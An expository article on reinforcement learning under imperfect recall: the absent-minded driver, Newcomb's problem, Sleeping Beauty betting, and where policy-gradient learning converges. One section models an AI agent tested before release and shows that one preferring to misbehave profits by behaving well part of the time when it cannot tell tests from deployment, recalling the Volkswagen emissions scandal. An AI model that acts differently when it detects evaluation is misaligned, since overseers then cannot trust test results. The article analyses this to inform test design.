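# What reinforcement learners converge to under imperfect recall and duplicated decision points

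## What happens when a learner cannot tell its decision points apart?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to make decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can tell the situations it faces apart, and that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to the rule it uses to choose them. Both assumptions can fail. An agent may face the same decision several times without knowing which time it is, because it keeps no memory, because copies of it run elsewhere, or because someone simulates it to predict what it will do. The same rule then determines all of those choices, and the plan that looks best in advance can differ from the choice that looks best on any one occasion. Game theorists have studied such cases since the 1950s and philosophers since the late 1960s, but research on what a learning program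 ends up doing in them is more recent.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action and collects a reward, which is simply a number. The rule by which it chooses an action given what it observes is its policy, and the policy may be random: it can prescribe "left with probability 0.3" as well as "left". In many tasks the loop comes to an end, as a game or a conversation does, and one run from start to finish is an episode. The return from step *t* is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

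G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 that takes fifteen steps to reach counts for about 0.86, while with γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The problems below are short and have γ = 1, so the return is the payoff at the end. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, judged from the start of the episode.

Learning algorithms fall into two broad families. A value-based learner estimates the return each action would bring in each observed situation and favours the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, a standard value-based method, the learner takes an action, sees the reward, and moves its estimate for that action slightly towards the reward plus its best estimate of the return that follows. Such learners also act at random a small fraction of the time, because they cannot learn about an action they never try.

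A policy-gradient learner adjusts its action probabilities directly. It runs the current policy, estimates how the expected return would change if each action became slightly more probable, and moves the probabilities a small step in the direction that increases the return. It can settle on a probability of two thirds as easily as on a probability of one, whereas a learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value normally settles on a single action.

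An observation may not include everything an agent needs to choose well. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which the same view of a door could come from many different places, each of which calls for a different move. The standard remedy is to give the agent memory, either by feeding in its last few observations together or by using a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past. A policy that uses only the current observation is called memoryless. Memory is often enough in the maze, but it can't supply information that never reaches the agent, for instance because only a copy on another machine has it.

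### Information sets and absentmindedness

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree. Every possible course of events is a path from the root to a leaf, and every leaf has a payoff. Decision points that the agent cannot tell apart form an information set, so a policy must assign the same action probabilities at every point in the set.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give the definitions that later work uses. An agent has perfect recall if it reaches any two decision points in the same information set through the same sequence of information sets and actions. It has imperfect recall if the sequences differ for some such pair, because it once had information that would have distinguished the two points and has since lost it. The agent may have forgotten a fact it learned earlier or its own previous move.

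Absentmindedness is a form of imperfect recall in which one path passes through the same information set more than once, so the agent cannot tell whether it has been there before. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out that a step counter is enough to prevent this, because an agent that knows how many actions have occurred can distinguish any two points on the same path. An agent with a step counter can still forget other things, such as what its first move was.

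The distinction determines whether randomness can be useful. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a result that they credit to a 1957 paper by Isbell: without absentmindedness, for every random policy there is a deterministic policy with at least as high an expected payoff. Suppose the policy is held constant everywhere except at one information set. If each path passes through that set at most once, the expected payoff is a linear function of the action probabilities there, so it reaches its maximum when some action has probability one. The policy can therefore be made deterministic at that set without lowering the expected payoff, and repeating this for each set in turn removes all the randomness.

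The argument fails under absentmindedness because the same probability can appear more than once in the product along a path. The expected payoff can then contain squares and higher powers of that probability, so it can peak at a value strictly between 0 and 1. It does not always peak there, but for any tree with absentmindedness, the second half of the result guarantees that some assignment of payoffs to the leaves makes a random policy strictly better than every deterministic one.

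To benefit from randomness, the agent also has to randomize its action again on each visit to the decision point. Tossing a coin once, before the episode begins, to choose between two fixed policies gains nothing, because the expected payoff is then an average of the two policies' expected payoffs and cannot exceed the better of them.

### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver sits in a bar, planning the trip home along a highway. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both exits cannot turn back and ends up at a motel, worth 1. The driver is absent-minded and knows it. At an exit, the driver cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, and has no notes or other memory aids.

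Both junctions therefore lie in one information set, and a policy comes down to a single number *p*, the probability of continuing at a junction. An episode can end in three ways:

- The driver exits at the first junction, with probability 1 − p, for a payoff of 0.
- The driver continues once and then exits, with probability p(1 − p), for a payoff of 4.
- The driver continues twice, with probability p², for a payoff of 1.

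The expected payoff is

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of U, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where U = 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. The policy p = 2/3 is the planning optimum (also called ex-ante optimal), which is the policy with the highest expected payoff as judged before the episode begins.

| Policy | p | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin at each junction | 1/2 | 1.25 |
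| Planning optimum | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Always continue | 1 | 1 |

No deterministic policy gets the driver home, since home requires two different actions at points where the driver must behave identically. Under the planning optimum, the driver gets home in two episodes out of nine and ends up in the disastrous area in one out of three. If *p* is the probability of continuing, the expected payoff is U(p) = 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)². This curve is fairly flat near its maximum, so a learner whose *p* is off by a tenth loses only 0.03 per episode. In an experiment that judges a learner by its payoff alone, a policy that earns nearly the optimal amount may therefore still be some distance from the optimal probability.

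Randomizing helps more on a longer road. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with three exits. The agent earns 10 for taking the third exit, 1 for continuing past all three, and nothing for leaving earlier. If it continues with probability p at each exit, its expected payoff is p³ + 10p²(1 − p). The maximum is about 1.83, at p = 20/27 (about 0.74), compared with 1 for the best fixed policy.

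The story does not depend on a failing memory. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that a driver with a perfect mental picture of every junction may still be unable to infer that this one is the seventeenth. They also describe an older interpretation, again from Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests and act on different occasions. The organisation either has to give them all the same simple instructions or cannot pass messages between them. Under this interpretation, the driver at the first junction and the driver at the second are two agents following the same instructions.

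### Newcomb's problem and the second decision point

A second line of work starts from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that seems unrelated to memory. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophy. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds a thousand dollars and an opaque one that holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

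Taking both boxes brings a thousand dollars more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box already contains. Yet agents who take only the opaque box nearly always find a million dollars in it. Philosophers still disagree about which consideration should decide the choice.

The obvious way to predict an agent that is a computer program is to run it. One of the environments in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stores a copy of the agent and, at every step, uses it to work out how the agent would act if the history had been the same except that every reward had been zero. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online essay, claims that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator. If so, an agent in front of the boxes should take seriously the possibility that it is the simulated one, in which case its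 choice causes the prediction.

A predictor of this sort makes the policy choose twice, once inside the predictor and once in front of the boxes. Each run in which a policy makes a choice is an instance of that policy. If both instances receive the same observation, they belong to the same information set. Because both occur in the same course of events, the situation then meets the definition of absentmindedness, even though nobody has forgotten anything in the ordinary sense. The driver's problem and Newcomb's problem are the same kind of problem in this respect, but their instances are connected differently. The driver reaches the second junction only by continuing at the first. In Newcomb's problem, the simulated choice and the real choice both always take place, and the simulated one determines what is at stake in the real one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe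 Newcomblike problems as those with "several approximately you-shaped pieces in the world".

Some predictors forecast an agent's behaviour from its reputation or past actions instead of simulating it. There is then no second instance of the agent, only an environment that reacts to its policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give everyday examples in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*: human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's driving style, and users who adapt to what they know of a recommendation system. They point out that ordinary reinforcement learning assumes the environment's behaviour does not depend on the agent's policy. A Newcomblike decision process drops this assumption. Its rewards or transitions may depend on the policy as well as the action taken, so it can model predictors whether or not they simulate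 the agent.

### Where AI systems meet these problems

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) give several reasons to expect imperfect recall in AI agents, even though software has plenty of reliable memory.

A learner may be unable to tell its decision points apart because it has been copied. Many users may deploy the same program in different contexts, or one system may run on many machines that cannot communicate with each other. It can be useful to treat all the copies as a single agent, even though each has information the others lack. One example is a recommendation system that runs on people's phones and reports back only at the end of the day, when its operator wants to find out which content works. A deterministic policy would show everybody the same thing, so the operator would learn very little. It is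 better to randomise independently on each phone. This case matches Isbell's organisation almost exactly, with the phones as the employees.

Privacy is another reason. An AI driving assistant might take over whenever the human driver makes a serious mistake. It then has to judge how good the driver is in general without being allowed to store information about them, so every takeover looks like the first. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues add the case of a medical system that searches for blood donors and must delete what it learned about unsuitable candidates, in the spirit of the European "right to be forgotten". They built test problems on this pattern, in which the agent selects candidates one after another, remembers the suitable ones, and forgets having selected the rest, so it may select the same unsuitable person again. They compare this to a game of Battleship in which the player forgets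 every miss.

The case closest to Newcomb's problem is testing. Developers and regulators run AI agents in simulated environments before release, and these tests are informative only if the agent cannot tell simulation from deployment. Tewolde and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected emission tests. They add that the agent must also forget whether it has already been through a simulation, since it could otherwise use that knowledge to work out whether it is in one now.

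Their simplest example lends itself to the same treatment as the driver. An agent can act well or badly. If it acts badly in a test, the episode ends and it gets nothing. Once in the real world, it gets 10 for acting badly and 1 for acting well. The tester runs a test with probability 4/5, and at most twice. Suppose the tester makes that draw anew before each test, and let *p* now be the probability of acting well. The agent reaches the real world with probability 0.2 + 0.16p + 0.64p², so its expected payoff is

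U(p) = (0.2 + 0.16p + 0.64p²)(10 − 9p).

Always acting badly yields 2, because one time in five no test takes place. Always acting well yields 1. The planning optimum is to act well with probability p ≈ 0.55, which yields about 2.43. So even an agent that strongly prefers to misbehave does best by behaving well slightly more than half the time if it cannot recognise the test, whereas without tests it would never behave well.

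### The best plan, the single occasion, and whose reward

In each of these cases one policy determines what several instances do, and it can be judged in more than one way. The planning optimum is the policy that yields the most reward overall, judged before the episode begins. A per-instance solution is a policy from which no instance would gain by changing its own action once while all other instances keep to the policy. How the two are related is disputed even for the driver. Piccione and Rubinstein thought that a driver who reconsiders at a junction may rationally abandon the best plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accepted that the considerations at the planning stage differ from those at a junction, but denied that there is any paradox.

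A reinforcement learner adjusts a probability or an estimate after each episode and ends up wherever those adjustments stop. We can't assume that enough training will find the best plan. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that the planning optimum is NP-hard to compute, even when the tree is only three steps deep and contains a single information set, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Does learning lead to the best plan, or to a per-instance solution that may fall short of it? And does the answer depend on whether the learner adjusts its policy directly or chooses actions using estimated values?

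The driver's two instances share one payoff, so it makes no difference whose payoff the policy promotes. But copies on a thousand phones may each collect their own reward, and an instance inside a predictor may collect none. A policy could then promote the reward of the single instance that is choosing, of all instances together, or of the episode as a whole, and these can call for different actions. The policy's beneficiary is the instance or set of instances whose reward its choices promote. The beneficiary may depend as much on how the training procedure assigns reward to the choices that led to it as on the reward the designer writes down.

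## How do per-instance solutions differ from the best plan?

Much of the theory of per-instance solutions comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's claim that a driver at a junction may have good reason to abandon the best plan, and from attempts to explain what, if anything, had gone wrong. The dispute is over what the driver should believe about which junction this is, and what the driver may assume about the other junction when considering a different action here.

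### The driver's change of mind

The puzzle is simplest for a driver who cannot randomise. The best plan is then to continue at every junction and sleep at the motel, for a payoff of 1. A driver who follows this plan passes both junctions, so on reaching one, the driver should consider it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting would yield 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, an average of 2. Exiting therefore looks twice as good as the plan, even though the driver knew before leaving the bar that a junction would come up and has learned nothing since. The argument also undermines itself, because a driver who always exits never gets past the first junction, where exiting yields 0.

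Randomising does not remove the conflict. Suppose the driver sets out with the planning optimum, p = 2/3. For every three arrivals at the first junction there are two at the second, so a driver who counts arrivals gives the first junction a probability of α = 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein let this driver choose a new *p*, to apply both now and at any later junction. The expected payoff is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

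where 4p − 3p² is the value of starting from the first junction and 4 − 3p the value of starting from the second. The best choice is p = (7α − 3)/(6α), which comes to 1/3 when α = 3/5. The revision appears to be worth 1.8, against 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both junctions earns only 1 per trip, compared with 4/3 under the original plan.

The driver would not stay at 1/3 either. With that policy, three arrivals in four are at the first junction, and the same formula then gives 1/2. Applying it to 1/2 gives 5/12, and further revisions converge to 4/9. This is the only policy that the formula leaves unchanged, and it earns 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the best plan earns.

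The planning optimum would pass only if α were 1, which means that a driver who continues two times in three would have to be certain of being at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein considered that belief unreasonable. They also showed that the conflict can arise when the best plan is deterministic. In another of their examples, such a plan gives a payoff of 1, but a decision maker partway through it would expect 1.5 from switching to a different plan.

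### What one instance can change

Aumann and colleagues reject the step in which the driver chooses one *p* for both junctions. They argue that a driver at one junction controls only the action taken there. The driver knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other junction, but still can't control the action there. The driver should therefore take the behaviour at the other junction as given and ask only whether a different action at the current one would do better.

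By this standard the planning optimum is stable. With p = 2/3 and α = 3/5, the two actions compare as follows:

- Exiting yields 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing yields 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, because a driver who reaches the second junction and keeps to the policy there expects 2.

Neither action is better, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. For other values of *p*, the first junction has weight 1 and the second has weight *p*, in proportion to how often the driver reaches them. The advantage of continuing over exiting is (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p. This is positive below 2/3 and negative above, so 2/3 is the only per-instance solution. A driver whose policy is 4/9 would expect about 2.15 from continuing once and 1.23 from exiting, so would want to continue.

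The result depends on the driver being able to randomise. If the driver can only always exit or always continue, a best fixed plan still exists, but neither policy satisfies the condition that Aumann and colleagues call action-optimality in this problem, because at a junction the driver would want to do the opposite of whichever policy was in force.

Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same one-off test in their own article, crediting conversations with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson, and proved that every planning optimum passes it. But they disputed that it is the only correct test. Their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), asks why a driver should treat a change of action as a single event when exactly the same circumstances will come up again. They imagine a program that computes the driver's policy at each junction, then lets the driver either run the result or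 erase the program and install a fixed rule for the rest of the trip. If the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3, and the driver assumes that any earlier offer was turned down, some replacement rules look better than keeping it. By the calculation above, "continue with probability 1/3" is one of them.

In that story the driver can control what happens at the next junction. The disagreement is therefore largely about the problem's description, which does not say whether an instance can change only its own action or also the policy for later instances. Piccione and Rubinstein concluded that the standard decision tree does not specify which.

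In the same debate, Itzhak Gilboa removed the planning stage and treated the driver as two agents, either of whom may come first, each taking the other's behaviour as given. The symmetric equilibrium is again to continue with probability 2/3. In an asymmetric equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. The driver then gets 4 if the agent who continues comes first and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. Two instances of one policy cannot achieve this, since they would have to behave differently after the same observation. Lambert, Marple and Shoham later extended the one-off test to games with several players in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018), and proved that there is always a policy for each player that passes it.

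### Thirding and double halving

The names for the competing beliefs come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. When Beauty wakes, how probable should she think heads is? Thirders answer 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. Halfers answer 1/2, because she was certain to wake whichever way the coin fell. Double halfers still answer 1/2 after Beauty learns that it is Monday.

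Tewolde and colleagues define both beliefs for any decision tree. P(h) is the probability that the policy reaches decision point *h*, and P(z) is the probability that it produces the complete episode *z*.

- Under **thirding**, the probability of being at *h* is P(h) divided by the sum of P over every point in the same information set. That sum is the expected number of visits to the set, which can exceed 1.
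- Under **double halving**, an episode that passes through the information set at least once has probability P(z) divided by the probability of reaching the set at all. The number of visits makes no difference.

Dividing each episode's probability equally among its visits turns double halving into a belief about position. A driver with p = 2/3 then assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first junction, compared with 3/5 under thirding. Piccione and Rubinstein set out both rules in 1997 but took no firm view about which was right.

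The two rules assign different values to the trip. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that a driver in the bar values the best plan at 4/3, while a thirder at a junction values it at 8/5 and would refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop there. Under double halving, the value is still 4/3 at a junction.

Thirding still gives the right odds for bets that the agent can make on every visit. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion article by Aumann, Hart and Perry, a passenger can buy a $30 lottery ticket at each junction, and each ticket pays $100 if the trip ends beyond the second exit. The car continues with probability 1/2 at each junction, so seen from the start, a ticket has a one in four chance of winning and is worth only $25. A thirder at a junction puts the chance at one in three and buys. Buying at every junction earns an average of $5 per trip, because the passenger holds two tickets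 on every winning trip.

### Causal and evidential deviations

To choose an action, the agent needs a belief about its position and also has to know what else changes if it departs from its policy. A causal deviation changes the action of one instance and leaves every other instance on the old policy. An evidential deviation changes the action at every visit to the same information set, past and future. The reasoning is that an agent who acts differently now will do the same whenever it faces the same observation, and will have done so in the past. The names come from causal and evidential decision theory, which assess an action by what it causes and by what it is evidence for, respectively.

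Each belief can be combined with each type of deviation. For the driver, the combinations lead to these policies:

| Belief | Deviation | Stable probability of continuing | Payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | Causal | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Double halving | Evidential | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Thirding | Evidential | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Double halving | Causal | about 0.74 | 1.32 |

Causal deviation with thirding is the earlier calculation, in which exiting and continuing were both worth 8/5. Evidential deviation with double halving reduces to the calculation in the bar. Every trip passes through the information set, so double halving leaves each trip's probability unchanged, and an evidential deviation changes *p* at both junctions. The driver therefore maximises U(p) = 4p − 3p², as before.

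Evidential deviation with thirding double-counts trips that pass both junctions. The thirder's belief gives such a trip double weight, and the deviation then credits each of its two visits with the result of changing both. The driver therefore maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which peaks at about 0.53. In an online discussion of the article by Aumann and colleagues, a commenter attributed the error to the fact that a trip past both junctions involves two decisions but yields only one payoff. Piccione and Rubinstein's revised policies come from a closely related calculation, which holds α fixed while changing *p* and so settles at 4/9 instead of 0.53.

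*The absent-minded variations*, a short story built around the driver's problem, includes a version that tests this diagnosis. In it, exiting at the first junction leads to an extra decision point that looks the same as the others and where every choice has a payoff of 0. Each trip now contains exactly two decisions, so thirding gives every trip the same extra weight. The evidential thirder's answer returns to 2/3, although the extra decision point doesn't affect the payoff.

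Under causal deviation with double halving, the driver makes the opposite mistake and never counts the second visit in full. At p = 2/3, the driver values continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, and so also rejects the planning optimum. The driver loses very little here, but the loss can be larger in betting problems.

### Bets that expose a mismatch

Piccione and Rubinstein described one such problem. A coin toss decides whether a decision maker visits an information set once or twice. On each visit, they can accept a deal that gains $1.10 if there is one visit and loses $1 if there are two. A double halfer who thinks causally assigns even odds to the two cases and accepts every time, gaining $1.10 half the time and losing $2 the other half.

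In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock used the same idea to build a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives the numbers. The first bet, offered to Beauty on Sunday, wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. The second, offered at each awakening, wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer who thinks causally regards them all as fair, and a tiny bonus would make her accept. She then loses 5 whichever way the coin lands, because after tails she has taken the second bet twice.

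A halfer who thinks evidentially declines the second bet because she reasons that if she accepts now, she also accepts on the other day, so tails would cost her 20 while heads would win her only 10. A thirder who thinks causally also declines it, because she considers tails twice as likely as heads.

Briggs (2010) generalized these observations in *Putting a Value on Beauty*, showing that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty and its variants. Conitzer explains that a thirder multiplies the probability of each possible world by the number of awakenings in it, while an evidential reasoner multiplies the gain or loss in each world by that number. The two adjustments have the same effect, so an agent needs to make only one of them.

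Briggs also gave a Dutch book against evidential thirders, who count the two tails awakenings twice, once in their credence and again in the payoff. For example, at each awakening, Beauty can accept a bet that loses 30 on heads and wins 10 on tails. An evidential thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win 20 on tails, because she would accept at both awakenings. She values accepting at 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 30, or about 3.3, so she accepts, although accepting at every awakening loses 5 on average. If she has also taken a fair bet on Sunday that wins 25 on heads and loses 25 on tails, she loses 5 overall however the coin lands.

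Not all philosophers accept that the two matched pairs are equally good. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a sure loss for causal thirders in a generalised version of the problem, and argues that causal reasoning goes wrong by giving weight to outcomes the agent knows are impossible. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer's answer and accepts that causal decision theory is therefore unsuitable for the problem. Some philosophers have defended 0.53 as the driver's rational choice. The matched pairs endorse different policies, and this difference matters more for predicting what a learner will do than which belief is correct.

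### Three solutions, one inside another

A policy is an evidential equilibrium if no evidential deviation at any information set would improve it, judged with double halving. It is a per-instance solution if no causal deviation at any information set would improve it, judged with thirding. The planning optimum meets both conditions, but other policies can also meet either one.

Tewolde and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 working paper, *Can de se Choice Be ex ante Reasonable in Games of Imperfect Recall?*, with showing that every planning optimum is an evidential equilibrium and every evidential equilibrium is a per-instance solution. Neither implication holds in reverse. The result means that a *de se* choice, which an agent makes from within the problem using beliefs about where it is, can always agree with the best plan, provided the belief and the deviation match.

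The three differ in a small game. The agent chooses among L, C and R at one information set, which it may visit twice, and between X and Y at another. It earns 5 for playing L, then R, then X; 1 for playing R first, then Y; and 0 otherwise. If *l* and *r* are the probabilities of L and R, and *x* and *y* those of X and Y, the expected payoff is 5·l·r·x + r·y.

| Policy | Expected payoff | Per-instance solution | Evidential equilibrium | Planning optimum |
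|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, then X | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L or R with probability 1/2 each, then X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the policy is to play C, and to play X if that choice arises. An instance that plays L once earns nothing if the next instance still plays C. An instance that plays R once then plays X, which also earns nothing unless L came first. No change by a single instance helps, so this policy is a per-instance solution even though it is worth 0. An evidential deviation changes both visits together, so switching to an even mixture of L and R raises the payoff to 5/4, while switching to L alone or R alone still gives 0. Ruling out evidential deviations therefore requires checking mixtures of actions, whereas checking each action separately is enough for causal deviations.

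Playing R and then Y also withstands evidential deviations. If the agent plays Y at the second information set, R is an optimal choice at the first, and if it plays R at the first, Y is an optimal choice at the second. To raise its payoff from 1 to 5/4, the agent would have to change its behaviour at both sets together, but an evidential deviation changes it at only one.

An evidential equilibrium is, in effect, a strategy for a team with one member for each information set, where no member can raise the team's payoff alone. If there is only one information set, as for the driver, that member controls every decision, so the equilibrium is the best plan. Without absentmindedness, each episode visits an information set at most once, so evidential equilibria and per-instance solutions coincide, but they can still be worse than the best plan. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent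 that forgets its own first move can be stuck with an inferior pair of actions because improving on it requires changing both.

### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved in a forum post that every planning optimum is a per-instance solution, using concepts from reinforcement learning. The agent follows a memoryless policy as it moves through a series of states, and it sees only an observation, which may be the same in several states. Taylor assumes the expected number of steps is finite. For a given policy, let F(s) be the expected number of visits to state *s*, and let Q(s, a) be the expected payoff from taking action *a* in state *s* this once and following the policy from then on.

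The policy is consistent with causal choice under thirding if, for every observation, each action it ever takes has the highest value of

Σ F(s)·Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states that produce that observation. Dividing by the total number of visits would turn the weights F(s) into thirding probabilities, but would not change which action comes out on top. Leaving out the division also avoids trouble with observations that never occur.

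The proof is by contradiction. If a planning optimum fails this test, then for some observation the policy sometimes takes an action *b* although another action *a* has a higher value. Moving a small probability ε from *b* to *a* at every visit changes the expected payoff by about ε times the difference between the two sums. Episodes in which the agent acts differently on two or more visits contribute only terms of order ε² or higher. If ε is small enough, those terms cannot cancel the gain, so the new policy earns more than the supposedly optimal one.

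For the driver the expansion is exact. Raising the probability of continuing from *p* to *p* + ε changes the payoff by

(4 − 6p)ε − 3ε².

The first term is the advantage of changing one action (and the slope of the payoff curve, which matters for policy-gradient learning). The second comes from trips on which the driver acts differently at both junctions. In the comments on *The absent-minded variations*, Taylor works through the driver's problem and gets 2/3 by setting the first term to zero.

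The condition is necessary but not sufficient because it omits the second term. In the three-action game, the improvement from 0 to 5/4 comes entirely from episodes in which two instances change together, so a test that changes one instance at a time cannot detect it.

### Objections in the forum discussion

The most direct objection was that some policies that pass Taylor's test are absurd. If the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the end of the road 2, the driver should always continue. But always exiting also passes, because an instance that continued at the first junction would exit at the second for 0 instead of taking 1 now. Even the worst possible policy passes. If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the expected return is 1 − p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 1/4, and this policy is a per-instance solution because both actions have equal value there.

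Forum writers sometimes summarised Taylor's result by equating the planner's choice with causal choice under thirding. The post that drew this objection had already described a weaker claim as more accurate, namely that the planner's policies are among those that pass the test and something else has to select them. The objector replied that even this understated how implausible the test is. The objector's example is not a problem for the evidential version, because the example has one information set and an evidential deviation changes the choice at both junctions.

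The story's narrator lets the thirding probabilities vary with *p*, maximises the resulting expectation and gets the wrong answer. Its author asked Taylor why the theorem had not prevented this. Taylor replied that the condition tests a given policy and does not supply a quantity to maximise. One first fixes a policy, which determines these probabilities and the values of the actions, and then checks whether every action the policy takes is among the best. A random policy can pass when its actions have equal value, as in an ordinary game-theoretic equilibrium.

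Even with this reply, it is odd that a thirder at a junction values the policy 0.53 at about 1.67 and the planning optimum at only 1.60. One commenter observed that an agent already following a planning optimum will endorse it, but that other policies may look better from within the situation. It would then be circular to prefer the planning optimum because it has the highest expected payoff when judged in advance. The commenter suggested other reasons to prefer it, including that an agent that chooses this way has no motive to change its rule later or to hide evidence from itself.

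Critics also questioned the role of double halving in the evidential version. Double halving splits the probability of each episode among its visits, and the calculation then adds the parts back up, so the belief about position has no effect on the choice. They also objected that evidential deviations, as defined here, cannot coordinate actions across different observations, such as always playing R and then Y.

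### Linked choices after different observations

Conitzer shows that the natural remedy, extending evidential reasoning across situations that differ only in some irrelevant detail, can lead to a sure loss whichever belief the reasoner holds. An agent that accepts a bet in one such situation will very probably accept it in the other, and an evidential reasoner might take this into account.

In Conitzer's variant Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering Monday, and sees the colour of her room. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin says "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if it says "opposite". If she accepts everything, she loses 2 in all four cases:

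| Monday's room | Tuesday's room | Sunday bet | Bets in the rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is worth 1 on average, so both causal and evidential reasoners take it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three of the four cases remain possible, and each has one white awakening out of two, so thirders and halfers agree that each case has probability 1/3. The probability that the second coin landed on "opposite" is then 2/3. A causal reasoner expects 22 back from a bet that costs 24, and therefore declines it.

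An evidential reasoner who links the two colours treats accepting in a white room as strong evidence that she also accepts in a black room, because the colours play symmetrical roles. If the coin lands on "opposite", she gains 9 twice, or 18 in total. If it lands on "grey", she loses 24 once. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts, and the same reasoning leads her to accept in a black room. Always accepting these bets loses 3 on average, which more than cancels the gain from Sunday.

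Her mistake is to reason from a biased selection of cases. She counts the results of the black-room decision as results of the white-room decision, but seeing white rules out the only case where accepting in a black room loses money, which is when Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey. The causal reasoner avoids this bias by leaving the black room out of the calculation.

Beauty also avoids the loss if she reasons evidentially but considers changing her action at only one information set. She sees a white room at most once, so changing her action at every white awakening is the same as changing it once, and she declines the bet for the same reason the causal reasoner does. In the three-action game, though, the same restriction to one information set leaves an agent stuck with R and then Y. An agent that plans in advance doesn't need the restriction, because it compares complete policies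 across all four cases and finds that accepting in both rooms loses 3 on average.

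## Where does policy-gradient learning end up?

On average, a policy-gradient learner's updates follow the gradient of the planner's objective, which is the expected payoff of the whole episode. The learner does this without comparing complete plans in advance or reasoning about which decision point it has reached. But it can stop at a per-instance solution that is much worse than the best plan.

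### The REINFORCE estimate

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, due to Ronald Williams. After an episode, the learner computes a score for each decision, which is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with the policy's parameter θ. It multiplies each score by the return that followed the decision and adds up the results:

estimate = Σ G_t · d ln π(a_t | o_t) / dθ

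Here π(a_t | o_t) is the probability of action a_t after observation o_t. The sum runs over every decision in the episode, so two visits to the same information set contribute two terms. The learner then moves θ a small step in the direction of the estimate.

For the driver, let the parameter be *p* itself. The score is 1/*p* for continuing and −1/(1 − *p*) for exiting. The only payoff comes at the end, so every decision on a trip has the same return.

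| Trip | Probability | Payoff | Sum of scores | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit at the first junction | 1 − p | 0 | −1/(1 − p) | 0 |
| Continue, then exit | p(1 − p) | 4 | 1/p − 1/(1 − p) | 4 − 8p |
| Continue twice | p² | 1 | 2/p | 2p |

The contributions add up to 4 − 6p, the slope of U(p) = 4p − 3p². The learner therefore raises *p* when it is below 2/3, lowers it when it is above, and settles at the planning optimum. (The worked figures for the driver and its variants, here and below, are calculations from the formulas, not experimental results.)

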